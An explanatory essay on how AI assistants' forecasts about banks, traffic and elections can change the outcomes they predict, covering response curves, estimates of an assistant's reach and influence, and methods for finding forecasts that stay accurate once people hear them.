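# How AI Assistants Should Answer Predictions That Could Change Their Own Outcome

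## Forecasts that change what they predict

People who hear a forecast about themselves may act on it, which can change the chance of the predicted event. By contrast, predicting a comet's return does not change its orbit. Economists, pollsters and doctors all make forecasts that can affect the outcomes they predict, and so do AI assistants when people ask them about their banks, elections and health.

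The best-known example is a hypothetical bank run in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the sociologist Robert K. Merton. In 1932, a false rumour spreads that the Last National, a flourishing American bank, is insolvent. Depositors who believe it queue to withdraw their savings, the growing queue alarms others, and within two days the bank really is insolvent. By Merton's account, it would have lasted for many years without the rumour.

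Traffic forecasts tend to make themselves wrong. Suppose a navigation service warns of a jam on the ring road at five o'clock. Drivers who see the warning leave later or take another route, and the ring road is clear at five. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the reverse case, in which the service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to it, and the route fills up.

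### The basic terms

A *performative forecast* changes the probability of the event it is about. The rumour about the Last National was performative, unlike a prediction of the next eclipse. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the adjective comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that does something instead of describing something ("I apologize"). Belief in a *self-fulfilling forecast*, like the rumour, makes the predicted event more likely, while belief in a *self-defeating forecast*, like the jam warning, makes it less likely.

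These definitions are based on probability, whereas philosophers used to ask whether announcing a prediction switched it from false to true or from true to false. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) uses an example to show why that test is too strict. Smith leads Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin to choose between them. Smith loses only if all ten coins favor Jones, so Smith's chance of winning is above 99.9%. An analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had planned to stay home go out and vote for the expected winner. Jones now leads by nine and has the same chance of winning that Smith had. The broadcast made a Jones win almost certain, but because Jones could still lose, the older definition would not count the prediction as self-fulfilling. Kopec's version is the useful one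 for assistants because almost everything they might forecast involves some chance.

Two more terms describe how strong the effect is. The *baseline forecast* is the probability the event would have if the assistant gave no forecast, such as a 2% chance that a bank fails this year. The *response curve* is the function f that gives the event's actual probability, f(p), after people hear the forecast p. If a forecast of 2% leaves depositors calm, f(0.02) might be 0.02. If a forecast of 30% sets off enough withdrawals to raise the chance of failure to 60%, then f(0.30) = 0.60. In that case, the 30% forecast is far above the 2% baseline but far below the 60% chance of failure after it is announced.

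The ring road's curve slopes downwards. With a baseline of 80%, announcing 80% might cut the chance of a jam to 25%, and announcing 10% might leave it at 75%, so both forecasts would be wrong. These numbers are made up, and a real response curve is hard to draw. Ordinary forecasting is the special case of a flat curve, where f(p) equals the baseline whatever the forecaster announces.

The last term is *calibration*. A forecaster is well calibrated if, at every probability, events happen about as often as forecast. For example, when a well-calibrated weather service gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Calibration compares forecasts with what happened after people heard them, not with the baseline. A forecaster who announced a 90% chance of failure for many sound banks, and thereby caused nine in ten of them to fail, would be perfectly calibrated, even though people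 normally treat calibration as a sign that a forecaster can be trusted.

### Causing an outcome and merely being right about it

A track record cannot show whether a forecaster foresaw a failure or caused it. Merton saw this difficulty and called its result a "reign of error", in which a prophet whose prediction ruined a bank cites the ruin as proof of having been right all along. Some other test is needed to distinguish the two kinds of forecaster.

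Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes a counterfactual test. If a teacher thinks a pupil is gifted and the pupil does well, the test is whether the pupil would have done worse had the teacher thought them mediocre. If so, the teacher's belief helped produce the result; otherwise, it merely reflected the pupil's existing talent. Merton asked instead whether the belief was false to begin with, which often has no clear answer for forecasts stated as percentages. If a bank's chance of failing rises from 20% to 50% once a forecast gets out, nobody can say that the original worry was false, but Biggs's test still applies because the bank would have been less likely to fail without the forecast.

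Nobody can observe what would have happened without the prediction, so experimenters plant beliefs at random. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, describe the most famous attempt, which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson ran at an elementary school in the 1960s. They gave all the children an intelligence test, picked about a fifth of them at random, and told the teachers that, based on their scores, these children could be expected to make remarkable gains over the next eight months. When the researchers retested the school, the chosen children had gained significantly more than the others. Because the children were chosen at random, the teachers' expectations are the natural explanation, though King and Mertens note that later reviewers warned against overstating the size of the effect.

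Outside experiments, the two cases can be very hard to tell apart. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital model. One estimates a patient's chance of dying, and a high estimate may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. The other estimates the chance that a patient will soon be back in hospital, and a high estimate prompts extra follow-up care that may keep the patient at home. The mortality model then looks accurate and the readmission model looks wrong, even though the first may have harmed the patient and the second may have prevented a readmission.

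King and Mertens argue that forecasters normally learn of a mistake when events contradict the forecast, but a self-fulfilling forecast removes the contradiction, so neither people nor machines have any prompt to correct it. Kopec argues that if announcing a prediction is enough to guarantee the outcome, the outcome would have followed whether or not the theory behind the prediction was right, so a scientist learns nothing about the theory from observing it. An announcement that only influences the outcome can still weaken or reverse the evidence. In one of Kopec's three-voter examples, if the analyst stays silent, a predicted win is three times as likely if the analyst's theory is true as if it is false, but only twice as likely if the analyst announces the prediction. In a variant where the announcement moves different voters, the predicted win is evidence against the theory.

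### From Morgenstern to machine learning

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, raised this worry before Merton gave his bank example. In a 1928 book, he argued that economic forecasting, as then practised, was impossible, partly because any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman's *Fortune Tellers*, 2014). He illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes plans to ride to the end of the line, Moriarty will wait for him there, so Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can work that out too, so perhaps Holmes should stay on. *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) reproduces a passage in which Morgenstern held that no further knowledge could end this chain of guesses, only an arbitrary decision.

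This proves less than Morgenstern wanted. A forecast that influences its outcome can still come true, as the Last National shows. The case of Holmes and Moriarty is also unusual, because Holmes always gains by making Moriarty's guess wrong, while depositors gain nothing by making a forecaster wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by proving that under fairly mild conditions a public forecast can be adjusted for its own effect and still come true.

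Merton's essay gave the self-fulfilling case its name and left the self-defeating one, the "suicidal prophecy", to a footnote. Philosophers of science then took up both. The most careful early treatment is Roger Buck's, from 1963, and its standard example is a wheat forecast. An agricultural economist foresees a glut and a sharp fall in price, growers believe the forecast and plant something else, and the glut never comes. As Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, sets it out, Buck called a prediction "reflexive" only if it met four conditions:

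1. The prediction would have had a different truth value if its publicity had been different.
2. Without the publicity it got, the people involved would not have held the beliefs that moved them.
3. People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it.
4. Something about the publicity or its effects was abnormal, or at least unexpected.

The fourth condition rests on a distinction between the normal conditions for a prediction and perturbed ones, which Grünbaum (1963) singled out and endorsed in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper “Reflexive Predictions”*. Of all the conditions, it also holds up least well today. Once most drivers follow a navigation service, its forecasts are part of normal traffic, and it becomes unclear what traffic would look like without them. The same uncertainty applies to any baseline forecast for a question that people routinely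 ask an assistant.

Harel also objects that Buck's conditions cover only "social actors", when robots or advanced AI systems could in principle react to a prediction too. And because scientists cannot observe what would have happened without the publicity, Harel suggests they compare how well a theory predicted before people reacted to it with how well it predicted afterwards. If it did well at first and badly once people believed it, their reaction is a plausible cause. This is more practical than Buck's test, although many other things can change between the two periods.

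Philosophers mostly dropped the subject after the 1970s, and machine learning researchers later took it up again. Standard machine learning theory assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the process that generates its data. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues replaced that assumption with a distribution map, a function that takes a model and returns the distribution of data that results from using it. This is roughly the response curve extended from a single number to a whole model. In a standard example, a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

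Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, two of Perdomo's co-authors in 2020, point out a difference from the older economics. Morgenstern considered the effect of one central forecast about the whole economy, while the newer framework considers many individual predictions, each about or for one person, whose effects add up.

### What is different about an assistant

An assistant's forecasts are scattered in the same way. It gives them privately, on request, to very many people, whereas a newspaper or pollster publishes a single text that everyone can see.

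Because an assistant answers on request, its audience is self-selected. Many people who read a newspaper story about a shaky bank have no account there. People who ask an assistant whether the bank is safe probably do have one, and some reason to worry, so the assistant's answer may affect the bank more than the story does, even if it reaches fewer people.

Privacy matters because users don't see the replies an assistant gives to others. A driver who hears a jam warning on the radio can guess that other drivers heard it too, and may stay on the ring road because they expect others to leave it. A driver who gets the warning in a private conversation has less reason to think about what others will do. Outsiders cannot easily read the replies either, so a bad forecast may escape the criticism a bad headline attracts.

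An assistant may give nearly the same estimate to everyone who asks whether a bank is safe, even if the wording varies, so any error in that estimate pushes them all the same way. If ten thousand people each asked a different well-informed friend instead, they would hear a range of opinions, and some of their reactions would cancel out.

Finally, some assistants can act on their own forecasts. An assistant with access to a user's accounts might move the user's savings because of what it predicted, and the forecast would then affect events without any person having believed it. King and Mertens allow for this. On their account, a prediction can take effect once a person or an artificial system treats it as credible, and either may do so simply because the design of some process requires it.

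### The answer policy

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe drivers leaving a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road. Suppose a thousand drivers each ask for the fastest way home, and a country lane is faster as long as no more than 300 of them use it. "Take the lane" is good advice for any one driver but bad advice if all thousand receive it. No single reply makes a noticeable difference to the traffic, so someone who checked the replies one at a time would approve every one.

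We should therefore judge an assistant's *answer policy*, which is how it answers everyone who asks a given question, rather than a single reply to one person. One policy is to tell everyone to take the lane. Another is to tell everyone that the lane is faster for now and will clog if most people take it. The response curve and the baseline also depend on what everyone who asks is told. For an assistant, the response curve f(p) is the probability of the event once all of them have heard p, and the baseline is the probability if none of them gets a forecast.

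An assistant conducts each conversation separately and cannot know who else is asking, but it will still tend to give the same reply to the same question. Its developers have therefore in effect chosen a policy, whether or not they thought about it. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi et al., 2025) argues that forecasting systems that influence what they predict place new responsibilities on the people who build and deploy them. No individual user can observe the pattern across conversations, so it is hard to see who else could answer for it.

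An answerer then has four questions to settle. The order matters, because the reply to an early one can make the rest unnecessary.

1. Will the answers, taken together, move the outcome, and by how much? If they will not, the baseline forecast is the right answer and nothing more needs deciding.
2. If they will, is there a *self-consistent forecast*, meaning a p with f(p) = p, which is still accurate after people have reacted to it? There may be several, and they may have very different consequences.
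3. What form should the answer take? It could be a single number, a number with an open statement of its likely effect, or a *conditional forecast*, which gives one probability for each thing people might do in response.
4. Is it ever right to hold the forecast back, or to engage in *steering*, which means choosing a forecast for the outcome it will bring about?

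## Estimating how much an assistant's answers move an outcome

A forecast is an intervention if a different answer would have changed the chance of the event. To test this, the assistant can compare the event's probability if everyone who asks gets one answer with its probability if everyone gets another. Both should be answers it might reasonably give, and one can be no forecast at all. If the probabilities differ by less than the forecast's ordinary margin of error, the assistant can just give the baseline forecast. For example, if its traffic forecasts are usually off by five percentage points, it can ignore a half-point effect on the chance of a jam.

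That tolerance should shrink as the stakes rise, since raising the chance of a bank failure by even half a percentage point could mean losses for many people. Fybish and Susnjak likewise propose that developers rate a deployed model on two scales, the strength of its effect on the world and the impact of that effect.

### Four factors

To compare the two probabilities, a forecaster can split the effect into four factors and estimate each one:

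1. *Reach* is the share of the relevant people who ask.
2. *Belief* is the share of askers who believe the answer.
3. *Action* is the share of believers who then do something they would not otherwise have done.
4. *Sensitivity* is how much the event's probability changes when that many people act.

The relevant people are those whose behaviour can affect the event, such as drivers heading for a bridge. Multiplying reach, belief and action gives the share of these people who change their behaviour, and sensitivity turns that share into a change in probability. An AI agent that can move its user's deposits without asking raises the action factor to nearly 100%.

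Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the same kind of multiplication to estimate how much of the traffic to a rival shopping site Google could influence. They suppose that 80% of the site's visitors from search engines come through Google, and that 70% of those arrive while the site is among Google's top two results. They base the effect of a demotion on a 66% drop in clicks measured in an experiment, and reduce that figure by a fifth to be cautious. The product, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, is about 30%. A single small factor would make the product small, so neither a large market share nor a strong influence over users is enough alone.

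Counting the people an answer reaches can mislead when a few of them hold most of the power over the outcome. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* describes a projection from the summer of 2014 that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 if nobody did more to stop the epidemic. The true number was far lower, possibly in part because the projection served as a "call to arms" for the international response. Governments that could send doctors and money took notice, and the projection's reach among the general public hardly mattered. For a question like this, the estimate should give those governments most of the weight.

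### A bridge that jams

Suppose 5,000 drivers are heading for a bridge that jams when more than 4,500 try to cross. An assistant tells everyone who asks that the bridge will jam, and 40% of them stay away (perhaps 80% believe the warning and half of those have another route). If 5% of the drivers ask, 100 of the 250 warned stay away, so 4,900 drivers still reach the bridge and it jams. If 30% ask, 600 of the 1,500 warned stay away, only 4,400 reach the bridge, and the forecast is false. The forecast becomes false once 25% ask, because 500 of the 1,250 warned stay away and the remaining 4,500 drivers can cross without a jam.

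When fewer than 25% of drivers ask the assistant, a few more asking makes no difference to whether the bridge jams. A developer who tries the warning on 5% of drivers can therefore learn a lot about how they respond to it, but almost nothing about how their responses affect traffic on the bridge. If the jam still arrives on schedule, it would be a mistake to conclude that the forecast has no effect and give it to everyone.

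Real traffic varies from day to day, which makes the switch more gradual. The last column of this table assumes that the number of drivers reaching the bridge follows a normal distribution, with the figure shown as its mean and a standard deviation of 200.

| Share who ask | Drivers who stay away | Drivers who reach the bridge | Chance of a jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 5% | 100 | 4,900 | 98% |
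| 15% | 300 | 4,700 | 84% |
| 25% | 500 | 4,500 | 50% |
| 30% | 600 | 4,400 | 31% |

With a reach of 5%, the effect is one percentage point and the assistant can ignore it. With a reach of 30% and the same road, drivers and wording of the warning, a forecast of 99% is wrong by 68 points.

### Why the estimate must cover the whole policy

A single warning removes only 0.4 of a car from the bridge on average, so the estimate has to cover the answer policy, as with the country lane.

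The policy also covers questions that don't ask for a forecast. A driver who asks when to leave or which way to go can still get the jam forecast indirectly, because the assistant's advice depends on it. An estimate of reach should include these drivers as well as those who ask whether the bridge will jam.

An assistant's effect on an outcome can also depend on what other assistants say. Suppose 10% of the drivers ask one assistant, another 20% ask its competitors, and all the assistants give the same warning. The competitors' warnings keep 400 drivers away, which leaves 4,600 and a jam. The first assistant's warnings keep another 200 away, which leaves 4,400 and a clear road. Neither group of warnings would have prevented the jam alone.

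An assistant has to count everyone who hears a similar forecast from any source to judge whether its own forecast will be accurate. To judge what its own answer causes, it should hold the other forecasts fixed and ask what would change if it answered differently. In this example, a different answer would change whether the bridge jams, even though the assistant's users are only a tenth of the drivers.

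The more often competitors give the same answer as the assistant, the more their reach adds to its own. If only half of their users had heard the same warning and the rest had heard nothing about a jam, the combined reach would have been 20% and the bridge would still have jammed. Assistants that use the same news, traffic data and market prices will tend to agree, and to make the same mistakes, so an estimate should combine part of their reach.

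There is some evidence that AI forecasters share sources in this way. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of unusually accurate people, cites a test in which forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices in its prompt. It also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market after relying heavily on market-based trackers. If several assistants start from the same price, an error in that price reaches all their users at once.

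They may share underlying models too. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, surveyed the makers of the bots in its spring 2026 tournament. The ten highest-placed respondents, excluding Metaculus's own bots, all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Teams of bots made worse forecasts as they grew beyond about ten. Weak bots probably explain much of that, but a larger team should have cancelled out more of the bots' errors if those errors had been independent.

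### From the weather to a pub quiz

Tomorrow's weather is the easiest case because its sensitivity to forecasts is zero. The chance of rain stays the same even if a billion people believe the forecast and carry umbrellas.

A large company's share price is a little more exposed to an assistant's answers. Many people ask about it, but their trades are a small part of the market. If 10,000 users each buy $1,000 of a share with $5 billion in daily trading, they add 0.2% to that day's total, and professional investors who think the price has risen too far will sell to them. However, a respected name can move a price even when little money is involved, and a share sometimes rises on a rumour that Warren Buffett is buying it.

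A thinly traded share is much easier to move. If only $200,000 changes hands on a normal day, 50 users with $1,000 each add a quarter to the day's trading. Few professionals watch such a share. *Real-Life Examples* describes a comparable case from the betting site PredictIt. Before the 2018 Senate race in Michigan, an unknown pollster published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of the sitting senator, Debbie Stabenow. Nobody could establish that the poll was real, yet the price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. The partial recovery suggests that even in a small market some traders trade against such a move.

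With a small local event, there may be nobody to counteract the effect of an assistant's forecast. Suppose a pub quiz needs 30 bookings to go ahead, and 40 people are thinking of booking. Twenty of them ask an assistant whether it will be cancelled and hear that it probably will, and 12 of those decide not to book. The pub gets 28 bookings and cancels. A few dozen people decide the outcome, most of them have no other forecast to compare, and no one profits by correcting a mistaken one. The assistant's answers therefore affect the quiz more than the thinly traded share, although the order could easily reverse for a particular share or quiz.

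So the number of people who ask a question is a poor guide to how much an assistant's answers affect the outcome. Developers are likely to worry first about questions that millions of people ask, but the answers to some of those have very little effect, while the answers to a question that twenty people ask can decide the outcome.

### What is known about each factor

Reach is hard to estimate because the public figures count every kind of use and don't show how many people ask for forecasts. CTV News reported in 2026 that OpenAI's models had passed one billion active users, and Sacra, a research firm, cites an OpenAI manager's statement on 2 November that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users a week. If one ChatGPT user in a thousand asked for a forecast in a given week, that would be 1.2 million people. If their questions were spread over thousands of events in many countries, the answers would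 rarely affect an outcome, but a crisis could lead a large share of them to ask the same question on the same day.

The closest large measurement for belief and action comes from web search. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before users saw them. More than 80 volunteers used it for five months and made about 57,000 searches. On Google, moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two cut them by more than half. Combining a lower place with advertisements or shopping boxes cut them by 66%, the figure used in the calculation about the shopping site.

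These numbers show that many people follow a trusted system's guidance. They don't transfer directly to forecasts, because clicking takes almost no effort, whereas a driver who avoids the bridge loses time and a depositor who leaves a bank has to find another. On the other hand, a search page still shows the demoted result, while an assistant may give one forecast and no alternatives. I would not use this experiment to set a single figure for how many people would believe an assistant's forecast and act on it. For an easy action like changing route, a range as wide as 5% to 50% seems fair.

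Some people already bet money on AI forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports meeting one founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and another who said his was beating the stock market by 25%. Belief in AI forecasts may grow because of such stories, though they aren't evidence of how the typical user behaves.

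People have more reason to believe an AI system's predictions if it forecasts well, and AI forecasting has improved quickly. AI systems built for forecasting now roughly match the best human forecasters on standard questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms.

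The main objection is that the human forecasts on ForecastBench date from 2024. The institute adjusts for this statistically, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, unlike its own teams. Another objection is that forecasters can copy the market price that comes with a question. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August had reliably beaten that price, and neither had the superforecasters' median.

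Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running new contests between bots and its own team of ten professionals. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too small a gap to distinguish from chance. On a yes-or-no question, that is about the difference between giving the correct answer a probability of 70% and giving it 69.8%. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, equivalent to 70% against 57%. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer contest. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the separate Metaculus Cup in August.

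Most people ask a general assistant, which is somewhat weaker at forecasting than a specialised system. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated that ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems in November, and expected them to match top human forecasters by the end of the year.

All this measures skill at forecasting events that the forecast doesn't affect. Metaculus hides the bots' and professionals' forecasts during its contests, so the public can't react to them. To estimate its own effect, an assistant must instead predict what will happen if it gives one answer rather than another. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Causal questions are even harder to check, and the institute's researchers are using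 the strategy game *Freeciv* because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. A high place on a leaderboard is therefore a reason to believe an assistant's forecast, but only weak evidence that the assistant can predict how people's belief in it will affect the outcome.

### Measuring the effect from data

Four rough guesses multiplied together can be badly wrong, so measurement is worth some trouble. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's *performative power* as the most it can change people's behaviour or circumstances, on average, by changing its algorithm:

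P = the maximum, over the firm's possible actions a, of the average over all people u of E[dist(z(u), z_a(u))]

Here z(u) describes person u as things stand, z_a(u) describes the same person if the firm takes action a, dist measures the difference between the two descriptions, and E is the expected value. Because P is a maximum, the measured effect of any one action is a lower bound on P.

The assistant's power depends heavily on the choice of z. In the bridge example, with a reach of 30% and no day-to-day variation, if z(u) records whether driver u crosses, the warning changes it for 600 of the 5,000 drivers, so the assistant's power is at least 12%. If z(u) instead records whether driver u gets stuck in a jam at the bridge, the same warning changes it for all 5,000, and the power is 100%. The 12% covers reach, belief and action, while the 100% also includes sensitivity.

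Hardt and colleagues also prove a result that supports giving the baseline forecast when the effect is small. A firm that trains its model on existing data and ignores its own influence has an error at most 4LP above the lowest it could achieve, where L measures how fast the error can change as the data change. When P is close to zero, the firm can gain almost nothing by accounting for its influence. For this bound, P must include the firm's effect on the outcome it is predicting. The relevant figure for the jam is therefore the 100%, and the bound doesn't support giving the baseline forecast there.

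In these models, outside options and competition reduce a firm's power. Two firms with interchangeable services can each have none, but if firms collude, together they have as much power as a monopoly. Assistants that rely on the same sources can come close to this result even if their makers don't collude, which is a reason to doubt that competition will solve the problem.

Estimating an assistant's power over all users from an experiment on some of them requires assuming no interference, meaning that what one person sees does not affect what another does. This is reasonable for search clicks, since people rarely see each other's, but much less so for many of the forecasts that matter here. A study that warned single drivers at random about the bridge would estimate no effect on the jam, because one driver's change of route would not prevent it. If the study warned single depositors instead,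 it would miss everyone who would have joined the queue after seeing it.

#### What ordinary records can and cannot show

A developer often cannot tell from past predictions and outcomes how much the predictions changed the outcomes. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) explain why in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. If a model always gives the same prediction in the same circumstances, the developer cannot separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the circumstances.

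For example, let x be the expected traffic, and suppose the forecast always equals x and the recorded delays always equal 3x. Traffic might cause all of the delay, with the forecast having no effect. Or traffic alone might cause delays of 4x, which the forecast reduces by x. Both explanations fit every past day perfectly, but they imply different delays if the assistant changed its forecast.

The paper gives three conditions under which the effect can come apart from the circumstances:

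- **Random variation.** If the assistant sometimes gives different forecasts in the same circumstances, a comparison of the outcomes shows what the forecast did.
- **A prediction more complex than the thing it predicts.** Suppose delays depend on traffic in a straight line, but the forecast is x + x². Any curve in the delays must then come from the forecast. This works only if the straight-line assumption is right and the two effects simply add together.
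- **Predictions in separate categories.** If the assistant issues a warning only when the chance of a jam passes 50%, days at 49% and 51% are almost alike except for the warning. Comparing them shows its effect near the threshold, but extending the result to other days takes further assumptions.

All three require the developer to have recorded the predictions, which most datasets leave out. An assistant's developer would have to record which forecast each user received, which reduces users' privacy.

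#### Randomised answers and their cost

Randomisation needs the fewest assumptions but is the hardest to justify. It can mean giving some people a forecast that the assistant considers worse than the one it gives others. According to the same paper, random predictions in the lending example would mean random interest rates for people who need loans. A user who asks whether a bank is safe has not agreed to take part in an experiment, and neither have the bank's other depositors, who may bear much of the harm.

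Some kinds of variation compromise the answers less. Language models usually produce slightly different answers each time, and Metaculus's own bots forecast every question five times and combine the results. If 100 users ask about the bridge and hear anything from 66% to 74%, a developer can check whether those who heard higher numbers were more likely to stay away, without giving anyone a number the assistant would not have given anyway. The developer could also vary details where the assistant has no reason to prefer one version, such as whether it writes "70%" or "7 in 10", or whether it mentions the jam before or after the alternative route.

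But small differences produce small effects, which take very many users to detect. And because all 100 users share one bridge, comparing them can measure belief and action but not sensitivity. To measure sensitivity, the developer would have to vary the policy by day or by bridge, so that everyone who asks about a given bridge on a given day gets similar treatment. I think this can be defensible for traffic if the developer notifies users and limits how far the forecasts may vary. For bank failures, the harm from one unlucky draw is too large, so it would be better to rely on estimates from milder cases, with wide margins.

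### When the assistant does not know its reach

An assistant that cannot tell how many people are asking can start by assuming that everyone relevant asks, believes the answer and acts on it. If the event's probability would still hardly change, as with the weather, the assistant can give the baseline forecast without estimating how many people its answer reaches.

If the event would move, the assistant can calculate the reach at which its answer would start to fail. For the bridge, 500 drivers have to stay away and 40% of those warned do so, so the critical reach is 500 / (5,000 × 0.4), or 25%. The assistant then only needs to judge whether the true reach is likely to be near or above 25%, which is much easier than estimating it exactly. The critical reach also depends on the other factors, which are uncertain too. If as many as 80% of warned drivers might stay away, it falls to 12.5%.

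The assistant can estimate reach partly from the question itself. Reach is probably high if the question comes during a sudden crisis, if it concerns a small group of people with a shared reason to worry, or if there are no other public forecasts. It is probably low if the question is about one of many similar bridges on an ordinary day. When the plausible range is, say, 5% to 40%, it includes the critical value, so the assistant should treat the forecast as performative even though it may turn out not to be.

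Developers can narrow that range by counting how many conversations have mentioned the bridge in the past hour and passing the total to the assistant, without showing it what any particular user wrote. They cannot count the drivers who asked a competitor's assistant, so the total is a minimum.

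## Finding a forecast that stays accurate once people hear it

When an assistant's answers change an outcome too much to ignore, the baseline forecast will be wrong once people hear it. On the ring road, announcing the 80% baseline cuts the chance of a jam to 25%, while announcing 10% cuts it only to 75%. A forecast between these two should be accurate after drivers react to it. If the relationship is a straight line through those two points, the chance of a jam after announcing p is roughly f(p) = 0.82 − 0.71p. The self-consistent forecast, where f(p) = p, is then 48%, because enough drivers change their plans on hearing it to lower the chance of a jam from 80% to 48%.

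### The 1954 theorem

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster keeps secret, from a public one, which people hear and may act on. They studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers plan around the forecast price, while Herbert Simon studied elections in which forecasts sway voters. All three found that at least one self-consistent forecast exists if the response curve is continuous, meaning it has no jumps.

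Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof for a single probability with a drawing of a square. The announced forecast runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom, and the resulting probability runs from 0 to 1 up the side. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The response curve starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and any forecast where it does is self-consistent. For several probabilities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology.

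The curve may touch the diagonal more than once. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can't happen if the curve's slope is always below 1 in size, so that changing the forecast by one point changes the outcome by less than one point. Between two self-consistent forecasts, the curve would have to rise as far as the diagonal does, which takes an average slope of 1. The condition is stricter than necessary, since a curve that slopes downwards everywhere can cross the diagonal only once, however steep it is.

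### Searching for the crossing

The theorem guarantees that a self-consistent forecast exists but doesn't give a way to find it. Roger Buck, the philosopher who set out the four conditions for a reflexive prediction, missed this distinction and took the theorem to describe a forecaster who keeps correcting the forecast for people's reactions until the corrections shrink to zero. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood the theorem.

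Repeated correction does work on the ring road. The assistant tries 80%, works out that the chance of a jam would be 25% if it announced that, tries 25% next, and so on. The forecasts go 80%, 25%, 64%, 36%, 56%, 42%, 52%, and converge on 48%. The assistant can do this privately and announce only the last number. If the slope is always between −1 and 1, this method reaches the single self-consistent forecast from any starting point.

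Repeated correction can fail when the curve is steeper. Suppose drivers react so strongly that near 50% the curve has a slope of −1.5 and crosses the diagonal at exactly 50%, so a forecast of 50% would be accurate. Starting from 52%, the corrections run 47%, 54.5%, 43% and 60%, further from 50% each time. Moving only halfway towards each new number fixes this, giving 52%, 49.5%, 50.1% and 50.0%.

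An assistant that knows the whole curve can skip the corrections and look at the sign of f(p) − p, which shows whether the outcome would be more or less likely than the forecast. If the curve is continuous, a self-consistent forecast exists wherever the sign changes.

### A bank with three accurate forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. They give the chance of a run as

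f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so all three forecasts are self-consistent. The sign test gives the same count. The outcome is 8.1 points above a forecast of 0%, 4.2 points below a forecast of 20%, 1.8 points above a forecast of 70% and 5.4 points below a forecast of 100%. The sign changes three times, so there are at least three crossings, and a cubic curve cannot have more than three.

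Repeated correction finds only two of them:

| Corrections made | Start at 30% | Start at 55% | Start at 65% | Start at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.6% | 53.8% | 66.0% | 94.6% |
| 2 | 19.5% | 52.3% | 67.2% | 92.6% |
| 5 | 11.2% | 45.4% | 72.1% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 22.3% | 82.7% | 90.1% |
| 15 | 10.0% | 10.4% | 88.7% | 90.0% |

The slope of the curve at each crossing explains the pattern. At 10% the slope is 0.4, so a forecast that is one point off is only about 0.4 points off after the next correction. At 90% the slope is 0.64, so errors shrink more slowly. At 60% it is 1.225, so each correction makes a small error about a fifth larger. A forecast of exactly 60% would not change, but repeated corrections move a forecast of 59% down to 10% and one of 61% up to 90%. Moving the forecast only halfway to the corrected value each time slows this drift but doesn't stop it.

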